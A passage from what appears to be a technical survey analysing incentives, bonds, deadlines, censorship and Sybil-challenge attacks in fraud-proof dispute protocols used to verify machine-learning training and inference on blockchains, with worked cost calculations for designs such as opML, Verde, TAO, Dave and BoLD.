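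That condition holds even if the deposit is zero, because rerunning the task costs money. But a griefer skips the rerun and picks slices at random or goes straight for the largest operation, which reduces C_ch to its transaction fees. The only other money it can lose is the deposit, for which Yao and colleagues set no minimum. A griefer also seeks its gain outside the protocol, so a $100 deposit won't stop one that gains $500 from delaying a competitor's result.

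The formula also omits the money a false challenger would win if the procedure went wrong. With probability ε₂, the challenger receives a share of the defender's forfeited deposit. TAO's 1,000 honest runs produced no false disputes, which is consistent with a true ε₂ of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, if the challenger's share is $500, a blind challenge is worth $1.50 on average before fees. A small deposit from the challenger is therefore needed to cancel out this gain.

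For an honest defender, Yao and colleagues give the expected payoff as

R_p − C_p − ε₂S

where R_p is the payment for the job, C_p the cost of running it, and S the penalty for losing a dispute. This has no term for answering challenges. If a fraction f of jobs attract a false challenge and answering one costs A, the payoff should be lower by fA. Suppose that a provider makes $0.10 on each job after all its ordinary costs, and that its half of the fees in a dispute comes to $2. One false challenge then cancels the profit from 20 jobs, and the provider loses money overall if more than 5% of its jobs are challenged. It would be rational for such a provider to leave, although TAO would never have ruled against it.

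The missing term wouldn't matter if the false challenger's deposit exceeded A and went to the defender. Yao and colleagues specify how the challenger and the committee share a dishonest defender's penalty, but their payoff for an honest defender includes no income from a losing challenger. In the *Hollow Victory* model, by contrast, a losing challenger's deposit goes to the party it challenged.

Giving the winner the loser's whole deposit creates another problem, because one person can control both sides. Lee considers a dishonest party that posts a false result and has a Sybil challenge it before anyone else can win. If the winner receives a fraction α of the loser's deposit D, the party recovers αD through the Sybil and loses only (1 − α)D. With a $1,000 deposit and α = 0.99, it loses $10. Lee notes that most rollups set α close to 1, while Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1%.

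If the defender receives the entire deposit from a false challenge, a provider can challenge its own result for little more than the fees, for example to keep the referee busy while a real challenger waits. A sensible compromise is to pay the defender a fixed amount for its answers and destroy the rest of the deposit or put it into a common fund. An honest defender then breaks even, and a provider that challenges itself loses the remainder.

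### opML's incentives

Conway and colleagues ask whether anyone will check results at all. In their model, checking costs C. A submitter that cheats gains B if it isn't caught and loses its stake S if it is. A validator earns R for catching a cheat and loses L for letting one through.

If submitters never cheated, validators would save themselves the cost of checking, and submitters would then start to cheat. The model therefore settles at a point where both sides act at random. The submitter cheats just often enough that validators don't care whether they check:

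p_c(R + L) = C, so p_c = C/(R + L)

The probability of cheating rises in proportion to the cost of checking. If R + L is $10,000 and an inference costs a tenth of a cent to check, the submitter cheats once in ten million jobs. Checking the example run by repeating it costs $200, which raises the rate to 2%. When checking costs more than $10,000, no validator checks. A larger stake for the submitter doesn't change the rate unless validators receive part of it as a reward.

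Validators, in turn, check just often enough that the submitter expects the same payoff whether or not it cheats. Conway and colleagues' theorem gives the probability of checking, p_v, as (B + C)/(R + S), but their proof gives (B + C)/(B + S). The proof is right, because a submitter expects −p_v S + (1 − p_v)B if it cheats and −C if it is honest, and these are equal when p_v = (B + C)/(B + S). With B = $100, C = $1, S = $1,000 and R = $500, the correct probability is 9.2%, while the theorem's formula gives 6.7%.

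Validators in this model can only choose whether to check. They cannot challenge a correct result, so we can learn from the equilibrium how often submitters cheat but nothing about griefing.

Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" as a remedy for lazy validators. Before revealing its result, the submitter posts a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each validator hashes the result with its own address and must respond if the hash falls below a set threshold. A validator that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it has to respond. If it fails to respond when required, it loses a deposit G. Half of the deposit goes to the submitter, and the contract destroys the rest. Checking is always worthwhile if pG > C, where p is the probability of having to respond and C is the cost of checking.

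Their example has C = $0.001, p = 0.1% and G = $1, which makes pG equal to C instead of greater. Adding a few cents to the deposit fixes this for an inference. At the same p, each validator would have to deposit more than $1 billion for a job that costs $1 million to check.

That figure is somewhat unfair to the design, since p need not stay at 0.1%. Conway and colleagues keep it low to save on response fees, which they assume to be $1. Their formula for the cheapest p is √(rC/t), where r is the interest cost of the deposit and t is the fee. With their r of 0.001 and a $1 million job, the formula gives about 32, but a probability can't exceed 1. The sensible choice is therefore to make every validator respond every time, and the deposit then only has to exceed $1 million. Each validator still has to do $1 million of computing, however. If submitters respond by never cheating, nobody earns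 R, and every validator loses C on every job. The client would have to pay the validators, and opML's model includes no such payment.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, describes a similar test for rollups that picks one validator at random and requires it to supply the two hashes directly beneath the posted root. The penalty for failing must be at least the cost of checking times the number of validators, divided by the probability of a test. For ten validators and a test in 0.28% of cases, Lee calculates a minimum penalty of about $500, assuming that checking costs about $0.14 for every ten minutes of rollup activity. If checking cost $200, as in the example run, the penalty would have to be over $700,000.

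### Bonds that cover the defender's GPU time

Compensating a defender takes much less money than forcing validators to check, because a defender with N checkpoints redoes at most 1/(N − 1) of the job. A compensation bond for the example run would be about $10.50 with 20 checkpoints and $2 with 100, plus the defender's fees. For a $100 million training run, it would be about $5.3 million with 20 checkpoints and $1 million with 100.

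The referee can't observe how much GPU time a defender used, and a defender that could set its own repayment would exaggerate. Repayment is difficult even when all the costs arise on the blockchain. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that the contract can determine which result won but not which of the bonds posted during the dispute came from honest parties. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party gas costs*, the foundation repays gas outside the contract, partly because tracking it inside would require much extra bookkeeping. For GPU time, the parties would have to agree on a price list before the job starts, based on the length of the run, the number of checkpoints and the price of a GPU-hour.

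The price list should use the number of checkpoints the provider promised to keep, regardless of how many it kept. Otherwise a dishonest provider could store only the starting weights and make anyone who challenges its result post a bond for the entire cost of the run. Clients also have good reason to insist on many checkpoints, because storing more of them lowers the bond. For a hypothetical trillion-parameter model with 12 TB checkpoints, going from 20 to 100 would take another 960 TB of storage. At $100 per terabyte, that would cost $96,000 and lower the bond for a $100 million run by over $4 million.

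A bond of this size also keeps out honest challengers that can't afford it. A challenger that repeated the entire $100 million run can presumably raise another $5 million. But an employee of the provider might know that someone swapped the training data at a certain step, or a university group might have rerun a few steps from a published checkpoint. Either could be certain of the error after spending a few thousand dollars and still need $5 million to start a dispute. They'd get the money back if they won, but they'd have to raise it first, and they could lose it by missing a deadline.

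Arbitrum's documentation proposes challenge bonds in this range, totaling 1,110 ETH to take a dispute to its end, or about $2.2 million at $2,000 per ether. It sizes them by the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Honest parties who can't afford this alone can pool their money. Pooling is easier on a rollup, where anyone with an ordinary server can check which side is right before contributing. In a dispute over a $100 million training run, potential backers would have to repeat at least part of the run or take the challenger's word.

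Lowering the bond lets more people bring challenges but makes griefing cheaper. With a $500,000 bond, a false challenge to the $100 million run costs the defender over ten times what the attacker loses. Raising the bond above the defender's costs deters more attackers but also excludes more honest challengers. *Fraud Proof Protocols* derives a bond of √(TP) for an attacker with budget T and a cost of P per challenge, assuming that the defender must also post one bond and receives no compensation. For T = $100 million and P = $5.3 million, the bond is $23 million and the defender's total cost is up to $46 million. A compensation bond seems a better starting point for training, because it covers the defender's costs and is less than a quarter the size of the $23 million bond. The defender must still pay for its GPU time until the verdict, and with many simultaneous challengers that could exceed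 its funds.

### Prover-killer attacks on rollups

A compensation bond only works if the price list is accurate. Gas fees can be inaccurate on rollups that rely on cryptographic proofs, because the fees reflect the work of executing a transaction, but the rollup also has to prove that it executed the transaction correctly. In *Unaligned Incentives*, Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025) looked for transactions that take little computation to execute but a lot to prove.

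The proof system needed a median of 369 processor cycles per unit of gas for Ethereum's basic instructions, while MODEXP, a built-in function for modular exponentiation, needed 2,962. Blocks were then filled with the most underpriced operations and proved on one A100 GPU, on a machine that cost $5.07 an hour. An ordinary block took about 320 seconds to prove and cost $0.45.

| Operation filling the block | Fees paid | Proving cost | Proving time | Griefing ratio |
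|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEXP (estimate) | $0.80 | $43.06 | 8.5 hours | 53 |
| Elliptic-curve pairing | $0.80 | $5.58 | 66 minutes | 6.0 |
| Signature recovery | $0.75 | $2.43 | 29 minutes | 2.2 |
| SHA-256 hashing | $0.80 | $2.11 | 25 minutes | 1.7 |

The ratios are the rollup's net loss divided by the fees the attacker paid. The MODEXP figures are an extrapolation, because the prover crashed after almost three hours, by which point the run had cost $14.46. Chaliasos and colleagues estimated the rest from the number of cycles, which is only a rough guide. The signature block needed less than a third as many cycles as the SHA-256 block but took longer to prove. At the rates they measured for other attack blocks, the MODEXP proof would take between 5 and 20 hours. Even counting only the $14.46, the rollup lost about 17 times what the attacker paid.

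These attacks exploit ordinary fees, and the rollups in question have no dispute game, but a price list for disputes could easily repeat the same mistake. A list based on the number of training steps or operations would undercharge for the slow ones, and an attacker that can steer the dispute would pick those. The safe approach is to base the price on the most expensive path through the dispute, measured on real hardware, although honest challengers would then usually pay too much up front.

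The rollup ZKsync Era changed its gas prices to reflect proving costs, at the risk of breaking programs that assume Ethereum's prices. Polygon zkEVM charges users for the actual cost of proving once it is known, so the rollup doesn't lose money, but users can't predict their fees. Chaliasos and colleagues also suggest a separate fee for proving. They point out that an attacker willing to pay Polygon's full price can still delay the rollup by occupying its prover for hours. A defender in a training dispute has the same problem when a challenger posts a generous bond. The defender will eventually get its $10.50 back, but it still has to find five hours of GPU time before the move deadline.

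## Setting deadlines when a move takes hours of computation

With 20 checkpoints, the defender in the example run needs five hours of GPU time for its longest move. If the referee allows six hours, a defender with a GPU half as fast loses, even though its result is correct. If the referee allows 25 hours, that defender has time to finish, but an attacker who computes nothing can wait almost 25 hours before sending made-up hashes. Any time the referee adds for slow honest parties also gives dishonest parties more time to stall.

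### Computing time and censorship time

Nehab and colleagues allow time separately for computation and for censorship, the blocking of a party's messages. T_m is the sum of pessimistic time estimates for every move that both sides make in a match. T_c is the total time an attacker can keep messages off the blockchain, either in one stretch or spread over many moves. For Ethereum, they set T_m at two hours and T_c at one week.

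Without censorship, the referee could set each deadline to the estimated duration of the move, and a match would take at most T_m. With censorship, the simplest fix is to add T_c to every deadline, in case the attacker uses its whole week on one move. But a dishonest party can then stall for a week on each of its own moves. If it makes half of the I moves in a match, the match can last

½ × I × T_c + T_m

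For a game with 13 rounds and one move per side in each round, this is 13 weeks and 2 hours.

A chess clock avoids most of this delay. Each side starts with T_c + T_m/2 on its clock, which runs only during that side's turns, and loses if its time runs out. An honest party has enough time if the estimates are right, because censorship takes up at most T_c and its own moves at most T_m/2. A match lasts at most 2T_c + T_m, or two weeks and 2 hours. To delay the result that long, the attacker must both run down its own clock and censor the honest party for a full week. If it only stalls, the match takes at most one week and 2 hours.

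On a rollup, computation accounts for only one of the 169 hours on each clock. Part of that hour is for producing a cryptographic proof of the final step, and Nehab and colleagues note that a shorter T_m would require faster, more expensive hardware.

In a training dispute, T_m grows with the length of the run. Suppose a provider trains a model for 90 days and keeps 20 checkpoints. Recomputing 1/19 of the run takes 114 hours, which leaves 55 hours on a rollup's clock. An attacker could then win by censoring the defender for 56 hours instead of a week. A defender with hardware half as fast would need 227 hours and would lose without any censorship. The referee therefore has to set T_m separately for each job.

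### The slack factor

The slack factor is the time allowed for a move divided by the time the computation takes on the defender's hardware. A defender with a slack factor below 1 cannot finish in time. If the referee allows 25 hours for a move that takes five hours on an A100, a defender with an A100 has a slack factor of 5, and one with a GPU half as fast has a slack factor of 2.5.

Reproducible software can widen the gap between GPUs. The RepOps overheads that Arun and colleagues measured for Llama-1B compare each GPU with the same GPU running standard software. RepOps multiplies the training time by 1.67 on an A100 and by 4.74 on a T4. If the A100 is r times as fast as the T4 with standard software, then with RepOps it is

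r × 4.74 / 1.67 = 2.84r

times as fast. NVIDIA advertises peak speeds of about 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the A100 and 8.1 trillion for the T4, so r is roughly 2.4. This is only a rough guide, because training speed also depends on memory. With this value, the T4 would be 6.8 times slower than the A100, and the five-hour move would take it 34 hours. A referee that allowed 25 hours would exclude it.

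The gap also depends on the model. For DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, RepOps added 312% to the training time on the A100 and 258% on the T4. By the same calculation, the T4 is only about 2.1 times slower. A referee that admits both GPUs would therefore need to allow about twice the A100's time for DistilBERT and seven times for Llama-1B, before adding any margin for breakdowns. It would have to measure each model on each type of GPU it admits.

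Some delays don't depend on the length of the computation. A defender may have to find a free GPU, load a 12 GB checkpoint and restart after a crash. A slack of 5, which sets the deadline at five times the computing time, leaves 20 spare hours for a five-hour move but only three spare minutes for a 45-second one. A better deadline would combine a fixed allowance, such as an hour, with a multiple of the computing time.

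The referee could reduce the slack by specifying a minimum GPU before the job starts. This is reasonable for the provider, which has to own suitable hardware anyway, but it limits who can challenge a result. Yao and colleagues assume that challengers in TAO have computing power comparable to the provider's, which makes short deadlines workable but excludes anyone with a much slower machine.

### Dividing the time among the moves

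In the example run with 20 checkpoints, the defender answers the first request from its records, then computes for 5 hours in the second move, 15 minutes in the third and 45 seconds in the fourth. If the referee sets the same deadline for every move, that deadline must cover the longest one. At a slack of 5, each move gets 25 hours, so a dishonest party can stall for 100 hours over four moves. A single time limit for the whole dispute would be 5 × 5.26 = 26.3 hours.

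| Deadline rule (slack of 5) | Longest stall with 20 checkpoints, 4 moves | Longest stall with starting weights only, 13 halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Same deadline for every move | 100 hours | 3,250 hours |
| One budget for all moves | 26 hours | 500 hours |
| Shrinking deadlines, at least 1 hour each | 28 hours | 503 hours |

The budget and the shrinking deadlines allow almost the same total delay, but a challenger that disappears at once can hold up the dispute for 26 hours under the budget, while under shrinking deadlines it misses its first deadline after an hour. If a defender's GPU fails during the 15-minute rerun, shrinking deadlines give it 75 minutes to recover, while the budget lets it use any time it saved on the five-hour rerun. The referee could combine the two by giving each side a budget and also requiring an answer within an hour whenever the answer comes straight from that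 side's records.

The measurements for TAO support allotting most of the available time to the early moves. When Yao and colleagues split BERT-large four ways per round, the provider took less time to divide the graph and the challenger took less time to pick a slice as the dispute went on. The test was small, with eight disputes over eight altered operations.

The last move can be much slower than earlier ones. In an opML-style game, rerunning an operation that accounts for 5% of a 45-second training step would take nearly four minutes in a virtual machine 100 times slower than the GPU. If deadlines shrank with no minimum, the defender would have too little time for this move.

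A cryptographic proof would make the difference far larger. Nehab and colleagues end each match in Dave with a proof of one step of the computation, which works well because they can choose a small step. If proving a whole training step takes 10,000 times as much computation as running it, the proof would take 125 hours on comparable hardware, or 24 times as long as all the defender's other work. Proving an operation that takes 1% of the step would take 75 minutes. If a training dispute ends with a proof, the referee has to include the proving time in T_m, and the parties should first narrow the dispute to a single operation.

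The order of play also affects how long a match takes. In Dave, the two sides take turns, so T_m is the sum of their computing times. In Verde, both providers compute at the same time, with both clocks running, so the dispute's computing takes at most 26 hours instead of 53. Computing in parallel seems clearly preferable for training, where the two sides need the same states.

### When computing outweighs censorship

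In the example run with a slack of 5, each side needs about 26 hours to compute, so T_m is about 53 hours. If the referee is a contract on Ethereum, each side's clock starts at 168 + 26 = 194 hours, and a match lasts at most 389 hours, or 16 days. A match over rollup computation would last at most 14 days, so training adds only about 15% to the worst case for a run of this length.

The week allowed for censorship also usually protects slow defenders. An uncensored defender has 194 hours to do 5.26 hours of work. The T4 owner, who needs about 36 hours, would have 158 hours to spare and would lose only if the attacker censored them for longer than that, which would be very expensive relative to a $200 training run.

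For longer runs, computing takes up more of the clock. A run of length L with N checkpoints and a slack of s requires a computing allowance of sL/(N − 1) on each side. This equals T_c when

L = T_c × (N − 1) / s

With T_c = 7 days, N = 20 and s = 5, L is 26.6 days. For longer runs, most of the time allowed is for computing.

| States kept from training | Break-even run length, slack of 2 | Slack of 5 | Slack of 10 |
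|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 3.5 days | 1.4 days | 17 hours |
| 20 checkpoints | 67 days | 27 days | 13 days |
| 100 checkpoints | 347 days | 139 days | 69 days |

For the 90-day run with 20 checkpoints, each side would need 24 days for computing on top of the week allowed for censorship, and a match could last 61 days. With 100 checkpoints, the computing allowance would fall to 4.5 days and the longest match to 23 days. A client that wants its result quickly therefore has a reason to insist on more checkpoints besides the smaller bond.

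By contrast, the parties can redo a single inference in seconds, so nearly all of the deadline allows for censorship. With a week's window, a user would wait about 600,000 times as long as a one-second inference takes to compute. A window that long makes on-chain disputes impractical for most uses of a chatbot, though they may suit an occasional inference that decides a large payment.

T_c doesn't have to be a week if the main threat is bribery. Berger and colleagues model an attacker who pays the producers of Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. If the defender has to get m moves into any of b blocks, it can offer 1/m of its budget in every block until it succeeds. To stop it, the attacker has to match that offer in b − m + 1 blocks. The attacker therefore wins only if its budget is at least

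(b − m + 1) / m

times the defender's.

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 50,400 a week. If T_c is one week, the attacker needs 839 times the defender's budget to censor a rollup dispute with 60 moves. A Verde-style dispute with four moves is much harder to censor, because the defender can offer more for each move. Even if T_c is one day, or 7,200 blocks, the attacker needs about 1,800 times the defender's budget. If the defender sets aside $40 for its four moves, the attacker has to spend about $72,000.

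The real cost of bribery is probably higher. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of block producers include the transactions with the highest fees. To censor a transaction of 0.5 million gas in such a block, the attacker must fill the other 29.5 million gas itself, at 59 times the defender's price. This raises the one-day ratio from 1,800 to at least 3,800.

These figures cover only blocks in which the defender has a move ready to send. The attacker pays nothing for the 1,500 blocks that pass during a five-hour rerun, so the referee has to add the full computing time to T_c. A one-day T_c also offers less protection against an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks the network accepts, but that is a greater concern for a rollup holding billions of dollars than for the client of a $200 training run. With a one-day T_c, the deadline would allow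 more time for computing than for censorship if the run took longer than 3.8 days, as the example run does.

With a private referee, such as a client that receives messages directly from both providers, T_c can be close to zero. It need only cover an ordinary network failure. Computing then accounts for almost the whole deadline however short the run is. If both sides in the example work at the same time and answer promptly, the dispute takes about 5.3 hours. A party that stalls can extend it to 26.3 hours, so its attack gains 21 hours. In general, the gain is

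(s − 1) × L / (N − 1)

which is 19 days for the 90-day run with 20 checkpoints and 3.6 days with 100. Lowering the slack from 5 to 2 would reduce the 19 days to under five, but only by excluding slower honest parties.

### The challenge window

The chess clock starts only after someone has challenged the result. If a challenger has to repeat the whole run before challenging, the challenge window must be at least sL, plus time to get the challenge onto the blockchain. At a slack of 5, sL is 500 hours (21 days) for the example run and 450 days for the 90-day run, which is longer than any client would wait for a model.

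Storing checkpoints shortens this check only if the provider also publishes them. A challenger with 20 GPUs can then start one GPU at each checkpoint in the example run and check all 20 stretches in five hours. The total is still 100 GPU-hours, but a 25-hour window now gives a slack of 5. For the 90-day run, the same approach would require a window of 22.5 days to give the same slack. Several challengers could divide the stretches among themselves, but they would then depend on one another to check honestly.

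Downloading the 240 GB of checkpoints takes about half an hour at one gigabit per second. Publishing them also gives an attacker 20 true hashes to copy, but this does little harm, because all the stretches take equally long to rerun.

The provider could also publish each checkpoint during training, so that challengers can check the run as it proceeds. A challenger with the same hardware would then have only the last part left to check when training ends. This still means paying for the training twice, as with Verde's two providers, and a short challenge window is safe only if a challenger starts checking early.

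### Keeping checkpoints until the window closes

The defender has to keep its checkpoints for as long as anyone can still challenge the result. With a one-week window, a challenger can wait until the seventh day and then start a match that lasts up to 16 days, so the example provider may have to keep its checkpoints for 23 days. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 20 checkpoints would cost $1.12 for the first week and $3.70 for the full 23 days, while keeping 100 would cost $5.60 and about $18.60.

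The additional 80 checkpoints therefore cost $4.48 per job and save 4.25 GPU-hours, worth $8.50, each time a result is challenged. On cost alone, they are worth keeping only if more than half of all jobs are challenged. The better reason to keep them is that they cut the longest move from five hours to one.

A provider whose fine-tuning runs take an hour each would finish 168 of them during a one-week window. In *ReplayAudit*, 8 GB is enough to store every state of a run. At that size, the provider would need about 1.3 TB to store all 168 runs. This is affordable, but the storage needed grows in proportion to the window.

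The defender also needs a suitable GPU, and reserving one is much more expensive than storage. At $2 per hour, an idle GPU costs $336 over a week, more than the $200 the provider spent on training. A sensible provider would instead interrupt another job or rent a GPU when a challenge arrives, and the deadline must allow time for this. The problem is worse for large runs. A provider that trained on 1,000 GPUs for 90 days and kept 20 checkpoints would need all 1,000 again for almost five days, assuming its software could reproduce the run.

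Inference providers, too, may have to preserve their hardware and software setup until the window closes, though they have no training checkpoints to keep. For TAO, Yao and colleagues run the original inference with deterministic software settings, which added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. A provider that wanted to change its setup sooner could store the intermediate results, but this would take much more space per request.

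### What the published designs specify

None of the three machine-learning designs gives a specific length for its deadlines. The table compares them with Dave, which was designed for rollups.

| Design | Challenge window | Time for moves | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| opML | Required, length not given | Penalty for timeouts, no length given | Assumes there is none |
| Verde | Not specified | Not specified | Not addressed |
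| TAO | Required, length not given | Timeout in each round, no length given | Not given a time budget |
| Dave | One week | 2 hours for all moves in a match, plus a grace period | Up to one week in total |

The seven-day window of deployed rollups would suit machine learning poorly, because it is far too long for most single inferences and too short for anyone to repeat a 90-day run.

Conway and colleagues come closest to giving a time limit for opML. They argue that, with one dishonest verifier, the contract accepts a correct result within T_e + T_d, where T_e is the time to execute the program and T_d is the longest a dispute can take. In the example run, T_e is 100 hours and T_d is 53 hours, so the limit is 153 hours. But this limit holds only if every verifier runs as fast as the provider and can always reach the contract. If a verifier may be five times slower, T_e alone becomes 500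 hours.

Without the length of the challenge window, it is also hard to assess their claim that opML can be faster than cryptographic proofs. They note that opML finishes first when producing the proof takes longer than the window, and they cite a proof for a model of 1 million parameters that took around 80 minutes. A one-week window is 126 times as long, so opML would be faster only if the model were large enough that proving took more than a week, or if the window were much shorter.

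Conway and colleagues also suggest that their proposals to reduce the number of rounds could allow almost instant confirmation. But fewer rounds wouldn't shorten the challenge window, which applies even if nobody disputes the result.

In TAO, the provider's commitment includes the length of the window, the type of GPU and the software versions. Yao and colleagues set no minimum length. A deployment would need one, because a dishonest provider could otherwise choose a window too short for anyone to rerun the inference. Their time measurements exclude network latency, so they aren't enough to determine the minimum. On Ethereum, a dispute with 11 rounds and two messages per round would take at least 22 blocks, or more than four minutes, even if neither side had anything to compute.

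Verde can work without a fixed window, but it still needs a rule for a provider that never finishes or that stops answering during a dispute. A client that waits indefinitely lets a dishonest provider withhold the result without penalty, but giving up too early may mean rejecting the only honest provider. Verde's guarantee therefore depends on a deadline that the honest provider can meet.

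## Many challenges at the same time

An attacker with many identities can use them all to challenge one result, forcing the defender to win the same argument repeatedly. It can also use each identity to challenge a different result from the same provider. The two attacks put different loads on the defender because only disputes about the same training run can share GPU time.

### Disputes in series

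The simplest referee hears one challenger at a time. The limit of T_e + T_d that Conway and colleagues give for accepting a correct result in opML applies to one dishonest verifier. If m − 1 of the m verifiers are dishonest, it becomes

T_e + (m − 1) × T_d

where T_e covers execution and T_d a single dispute. With T_d at 53 hours, as in the example run with a slack of 5, fifty false challengers could hold up the result for 2,650 hours, or about 110 days, beyond T_e. A defender that answered promptly would cut this to about 66 days, because the challengers can still use up their own 26 hours each time. With a $10 bond per challenger, the whole attack costs $500 plus fees.

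The same limit applies to rejecting a false result. A dishonest provider can have its Sybils challenge the result and lose on purpose while the one honest verifier waits for its turn.

Conway and colleagues also calculate the probability that at least one of m verifiers is honest. If each is dishonest with probability p, this is 1 − p^m, or 99.9% for ten verifiers and p = 0.5. The formula assumes that verifiers are independent, which Sybils are not. If one attacker registers 40 more identities, the calculated probability rises although the number of honest verifiers stays the same, and the longest delay beyond T_e grows more than fivefold.

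Arbitrum's original protocol allowed several disputes at once but let each party take part in only one at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with N identities could exploit this. One identity backs a false result and the others back the correct one. The attacker arranges for the first identity to face the others before it faces any honest party, and each of them loses as slowly as possible. This delays the verdict by about 2N challenge periods at a cost of N bonds. With 50 identities and one-week periods, the delay is almost two years. Because of this attack, Arbitrum restricted the protocol to a list of approved participants.

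### Disputes in parallel

If the referee hears every dispute at once, additional challenges increase the defender's workload rather than the delay. Without trace commitments, three honest parties and 50 dishonest ones would play 150 games, and an honest party would be eliminated if it lost any of its games.

BoLD avoids the duplication by using trace commitments, so the honest side needs only one correct claim. Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker posts. Each period is long enough to cover the maximum censorship plus the time an honest party needs for its moves. For the example run, the limit is 389 hours, or about 16 days.

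BoLD gives each claim about a stretch of the computation its own timer, rather than giving each pair of opponents a separate clock. The timer runs as long as nobody has posted a competing claim about the same stretch. The referee combines these timers to decide which result wins. If an attacker posts a false midpoint and the defender needs five hours to compute the true one, the false claim gains five hours on its timer.

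On a rollup, the defender can respond to many claims almost immediately. Alvarez and colleagues assume that computing typically costs much less than transaction fees, but in the example run computing costs about five times as much as the fees. Fifty disputes about unrelated stretches would take one GPU 263 hours, while the timetable allows 26 hours for computing. BoLD's limit on delay therefore holds for training only if the defender has enough GPUs to work on all the disputes at once.

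### How many disputes a defender can answer

Suppose that a move takes t hours on one GPU and the referee allows s × t hours, where s is the slack factor. One GPU can finish s such moves before the deadline, so g GPUs can finish about

g × s

of them. A defender with one A100 and a slack of 5 can answer five equal disputes that begin together, and it misses the deadline in the sixth. The true limit is slightly lower, because five disputes leave no time for loading checkpoints or recovering from a crash. A defender whose GPU is half as fast has a slack of 2.5 and can answer only two, since it can't move half of a sequential computation to another GPU.

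Longer deadlines therefore protect against exhaustion but make delay attacks worse. The table shows this for 50 simultaneous disputes with a private referee. The disputes share no work, and each needs 5.26 GPU-hours.

| Slack factor | GPUs the defender needs | Extra delay from one challenger that stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 21 hours |
| 10 | 5 | 47 hours |
| 20 | 3 | 100 hours |

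A defender can increase its slack by storing more checkpoints than it promised. If the referee sets a 26.3-hour budget assuming 20 checkpoints but the defender stores 100, each dispute takes only 1.01 GPU-hours. One GPU can then answer 26 disputes within the budget instead of five. The extra checkpoints take up another 960 GB of disk space.

On Ethereum, the week allowed for censorship has the same effect. Each side has 194 hours on its clock, enough for one GPU to answer 36 disputes. But an attacker can combine a flood of disputes with censorship. With only one dispute, it would have to block messages for 189 hours to win. If it starts 30, the defender's GPU is busy for 158 hours, and the attacker can win at least one dispute by blocking messages for the remaining 37.

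Many parallel disputes also make bribery easier if the defender's budget for fees is fixed. In the model by Berger and colleagues, an attacker needs about $72,000 to stop a defender with $40 from making four moves in a day. If the defender must make 200 moves across 50 disputes, the same $40 pays only 20 cents per move, and the attacker needs $1,400. The defender would have to set aside $2,000 to restore its original protection. It could avoid most of this cost by answering several disputes in one transaction, if the contract allows it.

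### Reusing recomputed states

The g × s limit assumes that every dispute needs its own computation. When many challengers dispute the same result, the defender can often answer several disputes with one rerun. Suppose ten disputes fall within the same 5-hour stretch of the example run. The defender reruns the stretch once and saves a state every 20 steps. Each dispute then needs at most another 16 minutes, so all ten take 7.6 GPU-hours instead of 52.6.

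If 20 disputes fall in 20 different stretches of training, the defender can reuse little work between them, and they take about 105 GPU-hours, more than the original training. By then the defender has rerun every stretch, so further disputes need little extra computation as long as it keeps the new checkpoints, which take up 4.8 TB. Fifty disputes placed to cause the most work need 113 GPU-hours, compared with 263 without reuse. The defender can therefore meet a 26-hour budget with five GPUs instead of ten.

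The defender's total work is also limited. Verde's first phase and the recording of operations involve reruns at three levels: stretches of 400 steps, stretches of 20 steps and single steps. If the defender keeps everything it regenerates, it repeats the run at most once at each level, so no number of Sybils can force it to do more than 300 GPU-hours of work, worth $600. Reaching that limit would take a separate dispute over each of the 8,000 steps, and the defender would need up to 96 TB of storage.

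If an attacker makes up its hashes, all its Sybils disagree with the defender from step 1, so the defender reruns the first stretch once and answers them all for about the cost of one challenge, apart from fees. To spread the disagreements over the run, the attacker needs the true hashes. It can get them by running the job once for about $200, and can then make as many false claims as it likes, each departing from the truth at a different step. The computing cost per Sybil falls from $200 with one Sybil to $4 with 50.

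In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Victor Shoup, a co-author of BoLD, suggests that a rollup defender facing many challengers stop playing the game and prove the entire disputed result cryptographically. He puts the cost at no more than 0.8 ETH regardless of the number of challengers, so a proof becomes cheaper than playing once there are about ten. This isn't feasible for training. At Arun and colleagues' minimum of 10,000 times the original computation, proving the example run would take a million GPU-hours and cost $2 million, while rerunning all of it three times costs $600.

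Proving inference is more promising. A proof of a one-second inference would take at least 2.8 GPU-hours, or $5.60, and verifying it on Ethereum would add about 60 cents at the prices used earlier. If the defender pays $2 in fees per dispute, a proof at that price costs less than answering four challenges. But Conway and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model would need terabytes of memory or more, so proofs are probably practical only for small models.

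### Tournaments

A tournament makes the attacker's Sybils eliminate one another. If every match removes one of two claims and there is no censorship, 51 claims take six rounds. At 53 hours per round, the result is final after 13 days, and the defender faces at most one opponent at a time. Groups of four claims, with a match between every pair, need only three rounds, which cuts the delay to 6.6 days. The defender then faces three opponents at once, which one GPU can handle with a slack of 5.

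Censorship makes tournaments slower, because the referee can't eliminate a claim for a single missed deadline if an attacker may have blocked its answers. A simple bracket allows for a full week of censorship in every round. Dave, the protocol by Nehab and colleagues, spreads one week over the whole tournament. The referee demotes a claim that fails to win its group and eliminates it only after K demotions. Each side in a match gets a grace period of T_c/K, where T_c is the total time an attacker can censor. The attacker must censor for at least one grace period each time it demotes the honest claim, so it can do this at most K times.

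After each round, the referee forms new groups of G claims with similar numbers of demotions. This prevents the attacker from sacrificing Sybils that are nearly out in order to protect fresh ones. The total time is

R × (2T_c/K + T_m)

where R is the number of rounds and T_m the time needed for all the moves in a match.

Nehab and colleagues recommend G = 4 and K = 21 for rollups. With T_c at one week and T_m at two hours, a round lasts 18 hours, and a tournament with 65,536 claims takes at most 33 days, or 44 rounds, without censorship. Their table lists 64 rounds because it includes 20 that an attacker could add by censoring, which would bring the total to 48 days. The delay grows very slowly with the number of Sybils, and four billion claims would take 43 days.

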